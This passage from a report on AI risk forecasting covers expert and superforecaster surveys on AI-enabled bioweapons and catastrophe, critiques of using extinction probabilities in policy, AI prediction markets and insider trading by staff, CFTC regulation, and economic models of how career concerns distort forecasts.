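Readers of the study disagreed about whether that willingness was a fault. One pointed out that sceptics can appeal to the historical record, while anyone predicting a break from it has to explain why. Another answered that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people who have good forecasting records is strong evidence against it. That evidence would be stronger if those people had good records on AI in particular.

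### Biological risk

In the institute's 2025 study of biological weapons, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters estimated the chance that people would accidentally or deliberately cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. They also estimated how that chance would change if language models reached particular levels of skill.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly risk at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Superforecasters gave similar answers. If those rates held for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 3% at the lower rate and 14% at the higher.

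Safeguards changed the estimates almost as much. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell back to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from bypassing their models' safety rules and the law required makers of custom DNA to screen their customers and orders.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to a TIME article that Wish Pittsburgh republished. By April 2025, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had found that OpenAI's o3 could already match the virologists.

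Taken literally, the experts' answers then implied a yearly risk of about 1.5%. But a model passing a test years early may mean that the danger has come sooner or that the test was easier than people thought. Experts who imagined a model good enough to pass may also have imagined that it could guide a beginner through the work.

A later experiment tested part of that second assumption. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete three laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. It randomly assigned some to use only the internet and the rest to use mid-2025 language models as well. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares the results with forecasts that 77 people had made beforehand.

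| Novices who completed all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The difference between the two groups of novices was not statistically significant. Forecasters had underestimated how quickly AI would pass a written virology test but overestimated how much it would help novices in a laboratory.

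After seeing the trial results, forecasters lowered their median estimate of a major outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. Parry and colleagues also report that the answers moved closer together, which mostly hadn't happened in the XPT despite months of debate. The forecasters had also seen one another's answers, so these changes can't be attributed to the trial results alone.

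The trial can't show how much newer models would help. Forecasters expected that only 7% of novices would succeed with language models if the trial were repeated in 2026. If instead 25% succeeded with the models and 5% without them, the forecasters' median estimate of the outbreak risk would rise to 0.7%.

### The newest surveys

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its monthly panel, LEAP, about catastrophic risk in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports estimates for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

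| Median expert's chance of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold, which fits the later dates, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold. As with any conditional forecast, some of the difference may come from whatever makes progress rapid, such as intense competition between companies, so slowing AI down might not reduce the risk by as much as the table suggests.

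Even under rapid progress, LEAP's median for 2100 is slightly below the 12% that AI experts gave in the XPT. LEAP surveys a different and broader group, so the lower figure doesn't mean experts have become less worried.

LEAP also covered a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave a 62% chance of this happening by the end of 2050, the median superforecaster 70% and the public 35%. If it does happen, experts gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and a 25% chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives an overall chance of roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. Part of the forecast can therefore be checked fairly soon.

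A survey with a different design produced much more alarming estimates. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts can revise their answers over several rounds. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, their answers implied that 18 of the risks each had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic outcomes within five years.

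If the Delphi study's 18 risks were independent and each had exactly a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by about 2030. LEAP's median expert gave 1%, even under rapid progress. The risks surely aren't independent, but most of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophic". The Delphi study's list includes false information and the centralisation of power, which can do enormous harm without killing a tenth of humanity. A minister who heard both numbers without the definitions would not know how worried to be.

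A question's wording can change people's answers about the same event. The Effective Altruism Forum post *A major flaw* (2025) notes that respondents' estimates of existential risk in a 2023 survey by the institute depended on the question's wording.

### The case against using these numbers in policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction from AI. When they reissued the essay in October 2026, they added that newer estimates were no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general. The essay recommends forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects to policymakers, and Narayanan advises LEAP, which he considers extremely valuable.

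They first ask how anyone could justify such a number to a sceptic. An insurer can point to a reference class, a set of similar past cases such as accidents among drivers in the same city. Extinction from AI, they argue, has no such class. Forecasters can learn nothing from past animal extinctions or industrial accidents about whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

The blogger titotal similarly argues in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that a trend line based on deaths from AI so far would probably give a very low risk of extinction. But it would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear.

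This objection is convincing for extinction but weaker for the steps that might lead to a smaller disaster, because laboratory trials, past epidemics and records of cyberattacks provide some relevant cases. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a reference class a matter of degree.

A forecaster who has no similar past cases could rely on a model instead. Nobody has observed a catastrophic asteroid impact, but astronomers can estimate the chance of one because they have seen thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls with size. Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody has a comparable model of how technology and governments will develop.

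Researchers have begun to model narrower AI risks. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* explicitly models AI-assisted attacks. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) breaks a scenario into steps and links each to a measure of AI ability. Experts estimate how a given test score would change the probability of success, and superforecasters then question their reasoning.

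These models make it easier to see which assumption most affects the estimate and to replace a guess with better data, as the Active Site trial did for one step. But most of the inputs are still expert judgements, and *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* concedes that the links between capabilities and risk are too complex to map directly. Nobody has validated such a model against real disasters, so Narayanan and Kapoor's premise still holds for the final estimate.

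### Whether anyone can score the forecaster

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a forecaster's track record is little help in judging whether she exaggerates tiny risks, even if a good record might otherwise justify trusting estimates she can't explain. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is just as good but never answers below 1%. They calculate that, if true probabilities were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first forecaster would score better under the logarithmic rule, and about a trillion under the Brier score.

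Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions, nearly all about ordinary events. If both answered the same questions, all about independent events with true chances below 1%, roughly a thousand questions would be enough under either rule. That is feasible for insurance claims, or for AI systems that answer thousands of questions a year, but nobody has a thousand resolved questions about rare AI disasters. Success in forecasting other rare events also might not carry over to AI.

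The essay also suggests that estimates may be too high because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to study it, and because in some circles a high estimate signals commitment to the cause. Funding could also push estimates up, since Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 for LEAP from its programme on risks from advanced AI. None of this shows that the panel's answers are biased, and the superforecasters the institute recruited for the XPT gave low estimates.

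Narayanan and Kapoor give more weight to superforecasters than to AI experts because, they argue, domain experts forecast worse. The XPT's later results don't support this for AI. Superforecasters were further from the truth than experts on all four benchmark questions, although they came closest in the Active Site trial.

In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) defends putting probabilities on rare and unprecedented events. She worked at Metaculus and had analysed the XPT's data, so she was defending her own field. She argues partly that probabilities make forecasters accountable, because people can track who is consistently accurate about AI progress. This tracking works for near-term questions, but it can't yet show which estimate of extinction risk is right.

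### Justifying costly measures

The last part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is political. They hold that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A ban on releasing AI models openly, for example, would burden the people and companies who use them, and they could fairly ask for a justification. The median forecast of a panel whose members disagree by a factor of a hundred would be a weak justification.

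Yet officials often act on judgements about events whose probability nobody can reliably estimate. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan or another attack like 11 September without first agreeing how likely it is. The planners ask whether the scenario is plausible, serious and hard to prepare for. This is a good defence of preparing for AI disasters, but it also suggests that planners can manage without the disputed probability estimates. Preparation also usually restricts people much less than a ban does.

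A regulator who allows or blocks a release is deciding whether the expected harm is acceptable, even without stating a probability. But without one, critics can't see what the regulator assumed or check later whether it was reasonable. Stated numbers can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Lina Khan, as chair of America's Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the risk of AI catastrophe at only 15%.

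They propose choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and rejecting restrictions on AI development, which they think would probably make things worse. A reader of the essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would increase it, and that a sensible policy should also work if the risk turns out to be high.

Restrictions could also delay benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that forecasters in LEAP's next survey associated rapid progress with over a million fewer deaths from certain diseases and a ten-year rise in life expectancy. An official who uses LEAP's forecasts of catastrophe to argue for a slowdown should also consider its forecasts of benefits, though they are just as untested.

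### Comparing options

Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how a forecast changes under different policies, because an estimate of a 20% chance of disaster doesn't show whether any particular action would reduce it. The study of biological risk did this by estimating the effect of safeguards. Forecasters who disagree about the total risk may still agree that a measure would cut it by two thirds, and a regulator choosing between two measures of equal cost needs to know only which one reduces the risk more.

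Comparative estimates aren't necessarily more reliable. The philosopher Toby Ord and the XPT's superforecasters rank AI above nuclear weapons as a threat to humanity's survival, but Ord puts the risk from AI at 100 times the nuclear risk (10% against 0.1%), while the superforecasters put it at about five times. Ord uses a broader definition and a period ending in 2120, which may explain some of the difference. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that policies are even harder to compare, because making an AI system controllable is a normal part of building a product. Forecasters have no obvious picture of a world without safety work to use as a baseline.

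Absolute numbers are also needed to judge whether a measure is worth its cost. Suppose the two biological safeguards together cost $1 billion a year and reduce the yearly risk from 1.25% to 0.4%, as the median expert estimated. Against an epidemic that kills 100,000 people, they would break even if preventing each death is worth about $1.2 million. If the experts have overestimated the reduction tenfold, the figure rises to about $12 million.

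## Public markets on AI and trading by insiders

Anyone can bet on AI with real money at Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, or with play money at Manifold. Most bets are about which company has the best model, when the next model will come out, or whether someone will claim to have built AGI, and few are about harm.

### What people bet on

Product launches attract a lot of the money. Around the end of 2025, bets on OpenAI's latest model reached nearly $10 million, according to The Information, a technology news site. Prices on Kalshi and Polymarket implied an 11% to 15% chance that OpenAI would announce AGI the following year. On Manifold, traders gave even odds that AGI would arrive before 2036.

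OpenAI could claim AGI early to impress investors, or avoid the word altogether. The price in a real-money market on whether OpenAI will announce AGI therefore combines a forecast about the technology with a forecast about what the company's managers will say. Anyone who knows the managers' plans has a big advantage in trading.

Other markets rank AI models. Writing in Asterisk, a former technology chief of Metaculus who now runs the forecasting company FutureSearch found a few dozen AI markets, with $25 million of trading on which lab would have the top model on a given date. The author thought the markets weren't good enough to help anyone choose a supplier or a regulation. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" markets cover only a few days and settle by the rankings on Arena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer. FutureSearch sells a rival product, so the author has an interest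 in criticizing these markets, but it's hard to see how a regulator would use a weekly popularity ranking.

Lack of money probably isn't the main problem. If there were fewer than a hundred of these markets, their trading volume averaged more than $250,000 each, while the median market on risks such as wars and bank failures had $82,000. But a few popular markets can raise an average a lot. Volume also measures past trading, which may be much more than anyone could trade today without moving the price.

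It is unclear how accurate the AI prices are. Asterisk's accuracy scores combine thousands of markets on many subjects, with no separate figure for AI. The evidence is better for economic data. According to the law firm Katten's industry guide, *Trading on Tomorrow* (2026), a Federal Reserve working paper found that forecasts from market prices matched or beat those of professional forecasters. But inflation figures come out every month and have a long history, so that result may not apply to AI launches.

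In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, Scott Alexander lists important questions that the big exchanges don't offer markets on, including whether AI will be misaligned (pursue goals its makers didn't intend). He notes that such questions often take too long to settle, depend on a condition or are hard to resolve. Kalshi and Polymarket also choose their own questions, while Manifold lets users write them.

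Markets on AI harm would be especially difficult to resolve. Kalshi's staff decide the outcomes of its markets, while Polymarket relies on votes by holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA. Voters on the losing side forfeit tokens to the winners, so each voter does best by guessing what the majority will say. The majority usually picks the correct answer, but when Polymarket traders bet more than $100 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, the voters changed sides several times over whether one jacket counted. Deciding whether AI caused a disaster could be much harder.

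### Why the money goes elsewhere

Trading on prediction markets registered in the US exceeded $25 billion in 2025. By May 2026, one leading exchange was handling $4 billion a week, according to Katten. Estimates of sport's share of Kalshi's volume range from 81% to about 90%. On Polymarket, sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up more than 80% of volume.

Many fans enjoy betting on football matches, which are over in a few hours. Their money attracts professionals, who profit by trading with people who know less. A market on hospital admissions has few casual bettors, so experts have little to gain there. The people who would benefit most from the forecast can read the price without paying the traders.

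When Kalshi opened in July 2021, it tried public-interest questions, including weekly markets on COVID cases and vaccination, much as academic supporters of prediction markets had recommended. These markets averaged about $8,000 each. A week before the Omicron variant hit, traders gave a 3% chance that German cases would pass 35,000 in a week in late December, but cases did pass that level. Events given a 3% chance should happen occasionally, but Asterisk reports several other big misses. No hospital system or public-health agency seems to have used the forecasts.

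An agency that wanted better forecasts could have subsidised trading quite cheaply. With the liquidity parameter b of Hanson's market maker set to 10,000, a sponsor would lose at most about $6,900 on a yes/no question, and a trader would spend about $2,800 to move the price from 50% to 62%. The lack of a buyer therefore suggests that agencies saw little use for the forecasts, although they may never have considered sponsoring a market. Metaculus has published well-calibrated forecasts on health and technology for over ten years, and a former Metaculus employee writing in Asterisk says institutions have barely responded.

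The boom in sports betting has not so far led bettors to move on to more useful questions, as supporters of prediction markets hoped it would. Asterisk put trading in potentially useful markets at $534 million a month around the 2024 election and about $466 million a month in early 2026.

News does bring money to some serious questions. Asterisk counted 2,821 markets on risks, with $3.8 billion of trading, and geopolitics was the largest category. But a story usually has to be big before enough people will bet on it, so these markets can help people follow known dangers but are unlikely to reveal new ones. If only a few dozen employees know that an unreleased model is dangerous, a public market can reflect that only if one of them trades or talks.

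### Trades by OpenAI and Google staff

OpenAI has fired an employee for using confidential information to bet on prediction markets, including Polymarket. Wired reported the dismissal in February 2026, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading* reposts part of its report. Fidji Simo, a senior executive, had told staff in an internal message. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the trades, so outsiders can't see the evidence for its conclusion.

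Some traders on Polymarket may have used inside information about OpenAI. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain, where anyone can see what an account (a "wallet") bet but not who owns it. Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets as suspected insider trades on OpenAI events since March 2023, based on features such as a wallet's age, its trading history and the size of its bets. In the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser, 13 wallets with no history bet a total of $309,486 on the right outcome. Another new wallet appeared two days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023. Its owner made more than $16,000 by betting on his return and never used the wallet to bet again.

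None of this proves insider trading. One person may own several wallets, and a public rumour could have prompted all 13 browser bets. It would help to know how many new wallets bet on the wrong outcome, because anyone who searches thousands of accounts for lucky newcomers will find some.

In the Google case, prosecutors charged a software engineer with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering on 27 May 2026, according to Intelligize's *Easy Prediction for 2026* (2026). They allege that the engineer used internal tools to see Google's 2025 "Year in Search" rankings before publication, placed more than 20 bets on them and made about $1.2 million. The bets were not about AI, but engineers at AI companies can often see launch dates and test results in the same way.

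### The statement that leaked on Manifold

The clearest case of insider trading involved play money, and several of the traders later described what they had known. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, was collecting signatures for a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 20 May, someone who knew about the plan opened a Manifold market on whether another well-known letter or statement on AI risk would appear by the end of the month.

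Traders without inside knowledge quickly pushed the price down to 10%. Then the market's creator began buying Yes. Another trader had seen the text, the list of signatories and the release date. He told two others, and all three bought heavily. Some users noticed that Yes buyers tended to work in AI, while No buyers mostly did not.

The Center asked the creator to delete the market. He sold his shares, hid some of the comments and removed the market from public listings, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets and left it up. These steps made people more curious. Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, later said that an early leak could have left the Center without a press release ready. The market did reveal the secret, but the statement came out on 30 May, apparently as planned.

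The price never fully reflected what the insiders knew. Some of them agreed not to buy above 55%, so they could keep buying cheap shares without revealing themselves. They also filled the comments with jokes, which convinced some users that there was no statement. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that insiders were trading but unsure about the date. He put the chance at 55% the day before publication and lost money.

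The price was about 59% shortly before the news spread, up from 10% earlier, which improved its Brier score from 0.81 to 0.17. Inside information made the forecast much better, but the price stayed well below 100% because the insiders profited from hiding what they knew.

### What insiders do to a market

Alexander argues that insider trading is bad for other traders but good for people who only want the information. The Manifold case partly supports him. But the insider profits from the other traders, and they can leave the market.

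Suppose a dealer buys and sells contracts that pay $1 if an event with a 50% chance happens. One customer in ten knows the outcome, and the rest are equally likely to buy or sell. To break even, the dealer has to charge 55 cents and pay 45, because each trade might come from someone who knows the outcome. If four customers in ten know it, the dealer has to charge 70 cents and pay 30. An outsider whose research suggests a 60% chance would buy at 55 cents but not at 70, so that research would no longer affect the price.

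Insiders may therefore make the price more accurate on the day they trade but make the market worse at reflecting information they don't have. This probably matters little for launch dates, which outsiders can't do much to research. It would matter more for a question such as whether AI will cause a major accident, where useful evidence is spread among many people.

A bet can also give someone a financial motive to cause the event. An employee who has bet that a launch will be late could delay it, and someone who has bet on an AI-enabled attack could carry it out. If Hanson's market maker opens at 2% with its liquidity parameter, b, set to 1,000, the most that anyone can win from it by making the event happen is about $3,900. At b = 250,000, the price is much harder to distort, but the possible reward is nearly $1 million.

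Insiders can also use bets to hide their plans. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, warns in *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) that people planning an attack could buy "No" contracts to make the attack look unlikely. If regulators relied on such a market, an AI developer could use the same tactic before a risky release.

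### Rules for staff

OpenAI's policies prohibit employees from using confidential information for personal gain, including in prediction markets. Intelligize says this bans only trades where inside knowledge gives an unfair advantage, so staff can apparently still bet on OpenAI using public information. The gunmaker Smith & Wesson, by contrast, forbids any bet connected to the company. A complete ban is easier to enforce because the employer doesn't have to prove what the employee knew when placing the bet.

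OpenAI is the only AI developer among the companies whose betting rules Intelligize describes. Anthropic has considered making all its employees sell shares through preset plans if it goes public, but those plans wouldn't stop anyone from betting on a model's release date. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine recommends that companies ban staff from betting on their employer and make those in sensitive jobs disclose their accounts. Even strict rules would be hard to enforce against an employee who tips off a friend who bets from an anonymous wallet.

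These rules also keep out the information that would most improve a forecast of AI risk, such as the results of unpublished safety tests. A company could collect some of this information in a market open only to its staff, but the public wouldn't see the price.

### What American law allows

Since 2000, registered American exchanges have been able to list a new contract by certifying that it complies with the law, without waiting for approval. A 2010 law lets the CFTC bar a contract on an event if the contract involves crime, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming or a similar activity that the CFTC has added by rule, and if the CFTC finds the contract contrary to the public interest. A bet on an accidental AI disaster doesn't clearly fit any of these categories.

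The meaning of "involve" mattered when the CFTC tried to stop Kalshi from offering bets on control of Congress, arguing that the betting itself was a form of gaming. In 2024 a federal court ruled that the event being bet on has to involve the listed activity, and an election is not a game. The Congressional Research Service's *CFTC Issues Proposed Rule Regarding Prediction Markets* (2026) explains that the CFTC dropped its appeal after its leadership changed, then adopted the court's reading in a rule it proposed in June 2026.

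The CFTC gave many examples in that proposal, though none was specifically about harm from AI. The table applies the agency's reasoning to possible AI contracts.

| Possible contract | Likely treatment under the June 2026 proposal |
|---|---|
| Congress passes an AI safety law | Allowed, because the event is a legislative act |
| A court convicts someone of an AI-assisted attack | Allowed, because the event is a court's decision |
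| National losses from AI-enabled fraud pass a set figure | Probably allowed, like a contract on a general crime rate |
| A politically motivated group uses AI to shut down a power grid | Very likely barred as terrorism |
| AI causes $1 billion of damage, by any route | Open to a ban, because terrorism or war could trigger the payment |
| AI causes $1 billion of damage by accident | Probably outside the listed activities |

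The rule would apply even to a neutrally worded contract. The CFTC said it would treat a contract on whether a leader is out of office by a given date as involving assassination, unless the terms excluded assassination. To list a broad contract on AI harm, an exchange would likewise have to exclude attacks. The price would then cover accidents but not terrorism or war, and a reader who took it for the total risk would underestimate the danger.

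The CFTC was hostile to contracts on violence for several reasons. People with the best information often can't legally trade on it, so the price may be wrong. Payouts could encourage attacks, and anyone who learns of a plot should tell the authorities instead of betting on it. These arguments apply fairly well to AI-enabled attacks but are weaker for accidents, though an employee who could cause an accident might still be tempted to profit from one.

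The policy favours sport over some of the more useful markets. Contracts on match results would usually pass the CFTC's public-interest test, while contracts on military strikes would very likely fail it, even though Asterisk found ample supply of and demand for forecasts of geopolitical risk. The CFTC would, however, consider whether a ban would push trading to less regulated exchanges overseas. A contract is also barred only if the CFTC acts, and by June 2026 its current leadership hadn't begun any reviews.

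The CFTC approved the final rule on 4 December 2026, according to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026). Exchanges will have to follow its final wording, which can differ from the proposal. Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting* reports that the rule takes effect 60 days after official publication and that Senator Adam Schiff wants Congress to overturn it.

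States are fighting the CFTC in court over who may regulate these exchanges. Courts have disagreed so far, and the Supreme Court may have to decide. In October 2026 the CFTC proposed to define event contracts explicitly as swaps, a type of financial contract it regulates, as The Legal 500's *CFTC Moves To Draw The Line Between Event Contracts And Casino-Style Gambling* (2026) explains. The dispute is mainly about sport, but a win for the states could affect AI contracts too. New Hampshire, for example, defines gambling as risking something of value on a future event outside one's control, which could easily include a bet on when OpenAI will release its next model.

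## How status and careers affect the use of forecasts

Gambling and futures law does little to stop an organisation from asking its own staff for forecasts. An American company can usually run an internal market legally if it supplies all the money itself, according to GiveWell's *A conversation with Robin Hanson on January 15, 2014*. Staff also know things about their employer's projects that outside traders don't. Yet Yagudin and colleagues found that most companies that tried such markets soon gave them up. Even Google had mixed results, according to Asterisk's *The Death and Life of Prediction Markets at Google*.

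Hanson argues that institutions don't adopt prediction markets because the people who would have to approve them often don't want an accurate public probability. Economists have also modelled several ways in which career concerns can distort forecasts, though most of this work wasn't about prediction markets. The main rival explanation is that forecasts often cost more than they are worth.

### Lost excuses and hidden motives

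A manager whose project fails would like to say that nobody could have seen it coming. Hanson argues in *Fail Faster*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that managers therefore try to prevent any record that people did see it coming. Their superiors go along with this because they could be held responsible too. As a result, organisations abandon failing projects too late. Hanson's examples are startups, which rarely admit defeat while they still have cash to return to investors, and government agencies, which rarely recommend their own abolition.

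A market price is a particularly awkward record because it is dated, many people contributed to it, and everyone in the company may have seen it. In *Heads In The Sand*, Hanson says that leaders talk as though they want better forecasts but often have other aims.

People would not admit to some of those aims. In an interview that Yagudin and colleagues quote, Hanson gives the example of someone who volunteers to run a hiring committee. She says she wants the best candidate for the company, but she wants someone decent who will be her ally. A market on which candidate would perform best would make it hard for her to defend choosing an ally. Similarly, a company may hire consultants mainly to show that it is dealing with a problem, and a market on whether they will solve it would be embarrassing.

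Prediction markets can also lower the standing of people whose job is to make judgments. In *Why don't more businesses use prediction markets?* (Marginal Revolution, 2006), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that the markets threaten top managers' control by making it obvious that most of these managers can't predict the future. He adds that many of the staff who bet in every market lose, which is bad for morale.

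Hanson was less sure of his explanation in the 2014 interview. According to GiveWell's notes, it is unclear why organisations are reluctant to use prediction markets, but people in power may resist them because they would spread privileged information and change views about who knows what.

A company might also be right to protect its managers' standing. A reader commenting on Econlib (2011) wrote that accurate forecasts lower managers' status, and that this harm may outweigh the benefit of better plans. For example, if staff work hard on a plan because they trust the manager behind it, a public forecast that gives the plan a 30% chance of success could make them work less. In that case, dropping the market would help the company as well as the manager.

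### One manager's incentives

In a hypothetical example, a project has a 30% chance of finishing on time and a 70% chance of being late. Without a forecast, the manager's superiors blame her for a late finish with probability 0.3, so her overall probability of being blamed is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. If she ignored a public forecast that gave a 30% chance of finishing on time, they blame her for a late finish with probability 0.8, so her overall probability of being blamed is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56. The forecast more than doubles her risk of blame, even though the project is no more likely to be late.

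The result changes if she can act on the forecast. Suppose the forecast persuades her superiors to give her more staff, which raises the chance of finishing on time to 65%. If heeding the warning lowers the probability that they blame her for a late finish to 0.3, her overall chance of being blamed is 0.35 × 0.3, or about 0.11. She is now better off with the forecast than without it. Fear of blame should therefore cause the most resistance among managers who cannot or do not want to change course.

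A manager whose project is going well should welcome a prediction market on it, because a forecast of a 90% chance of success would protect her from blame if the project failed through bad luck. Superiors could then treat a refusal as a sign that the project is in trouble. Hanson explains why they don't by comparing markets to cost accounting. A manager who objects to accounts looks like a thief because every firm keeps them, but if no firm did, anyone who proposed them would seem to be accusing colleagues of theft. Few firms use prediction markets now, so proposing one for a project suggests that people are not telling the truth about it.

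If Hanson is right, prediction markets are hard to introduce but would be hard to remove once most firms had them. His account is therefore difficult to test while few firms have them.

### Copying other people

People can also harm their careers by disagreeing with colleagues. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) showed that managers who care about their reputations may rationally copy one another's investments and ignore their own information.

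Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment with the same title, set out the model in full. Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to make an investment that will turn out either well or badly. Each manager is either smart or dumb, and nobody, including the manager, knows which. Smart managers receive evidence that tends to be right, while dumb managers receive only noise. The managers care only about how able they will look once everyone has seen the outcome.

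Scharfstein and Stein also assumed that smart managers' evidence is correlated. The economist Inés Moreno de Barreda explains this assumption in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding* by saying that smart managers "observe a piece of the same truth".

Suppose that half of all managers are smart and that success and failure are equally likely. All smart managers see the same evidence, which is right 80% of the time, while each dumb manager's evidence is right half the time. The first manager invests, but the second has evidence that the investment will fail. Their evidence cancels out, so the second manager puts the chance of success at 50%. The table shows how likely observers would then think it is that the second manager is smart, if they assumed both managers had acted on their own evidence.

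| Second manager's choice | If she is right | If she is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invests, like the first manager | 65% | 46% | 56% |
| Does not invest | 53% | 13% | 33% |

In a model of two managers who decide in turn, the second looks smarter on average if she copies the first, mainly because being wrong alone is much worse than being wrong along with others. The model predicts that she will copy him whatever her evidence shows, so observers learn nothing new from her decision. If the members of a forecasting panel gave their answers aloud in turn, the pooled figure could be little more than the first speaker's opinion.

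Scharfstein and Stein believed that herding required smart managers' evidence to be correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this is necessary only in a special case, which in this example is when success and failure start out equally likely. Suppose instead that the chance of success starts at 60% and the managers' evidence is independent. After the first manager invests, a second manager with negative evidence still thinks success is 60% likely. Observers would on average give her a 48% chance of being smart if she invests and 42% if she doesn't, so she invests. As more managers decide in turn, herding eventually becomes certain.

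By the same reasoning, concern for reputation discourages employees from warning about rare events. If a disaster has a 5% chance and an employee's evidence raises it to 9%, she will almost certainly look foolish if she predicts the disaster. Asking her for a probability lets her say 9%, although concern for her reputation can distort numerical forecasts too.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a newer model in which reputation matters less to people who already have a good one. They trust their own evidence more, and one bad outcome does them less harm. An organisation that relies on open discussion may therefore hear dissent mostly from its best-regarded staff, even if junior staff have seen more of the evidence.

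### Forecasting to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, studied people who forecast a number, such as economic growth. All the forecasters start with the same expectation, m, and each receives private evidence, s. An honest forecast is the weighted average

h = (τs + νm) / (τ + ν),

where τ and ν measure how precise the private evidence and the shared expectation are. Everyone later sees the true figure and uses it to judge who was well informed.

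Suppose the shared expectation is 2% growth, a forecaster's evidence points to 6%, and the two are equally precise. Her honest forecast is 4%. Observers who believe forecasts are honest would infer from 4% that her evidence pointed to 6%. But she expects growth to be 4%, so she would look best informed if they thought her evidence pointed to 4%. She can make them think so by forecasting 3%.

Observers who understand this incentive will no longer take the forecast of 3% at face value. Once they adjust for it, the model predicts that the desire to look like a good forecaster makes forecasts less precise than honest ones, but no longer pulls them towards the shared expectation.

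Contests have the opposite effect. If only the most accurate forecaster wins, a forecast far from the shared expectation has fewer rivals near it, so forecasters give too much weight to their own evidence. The forecaster in the example might say 5%. Yagudin and colleagues also warn that forecasting competitions encourage risky forecasts if they reward only the top places.

Data on professional forecasters fit the contest theory better. In the studies that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite, high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, which suggests that forecasters exaggerate rather than being too cautious. This is evidence against the idea that career concerns always push people towards the consensus. However, analysts often compete in published rankings, while an employee who forecasts a colleague's deadline usually has little to gain from standing out.

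In *Looking into Crystal Balls*, Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani tested the reputation theory in a laboratory. People who wanted to seem well informed reported their information more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain, and also when evaluators assumed they always told the truth. Both results fit the theory and suggest that honest reports are harder to get when nearly everyone already expects the same outcome, as with rare disasters.

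### Saying what the boss thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed how employees can be led to conform when nobody will ever learn whether their estimates were right. Hanson explains the basic model in *Why Yes Men*. A boss wants an employee to work hard on estimating some quantity. Because the boss can't check the estimate against the true answer, he rewards the employee for coming close to his own rough estimate. The employee then gains by finding out what the boss thinks, which doesn't help the boss learn the truth.

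Prendergast concludes that a firm may do better without performance pay, because its employees then have less reason to be dishonest. In the model, senior people also make more of the decisions themselves, because they can't rely on what their subordinates tell them.

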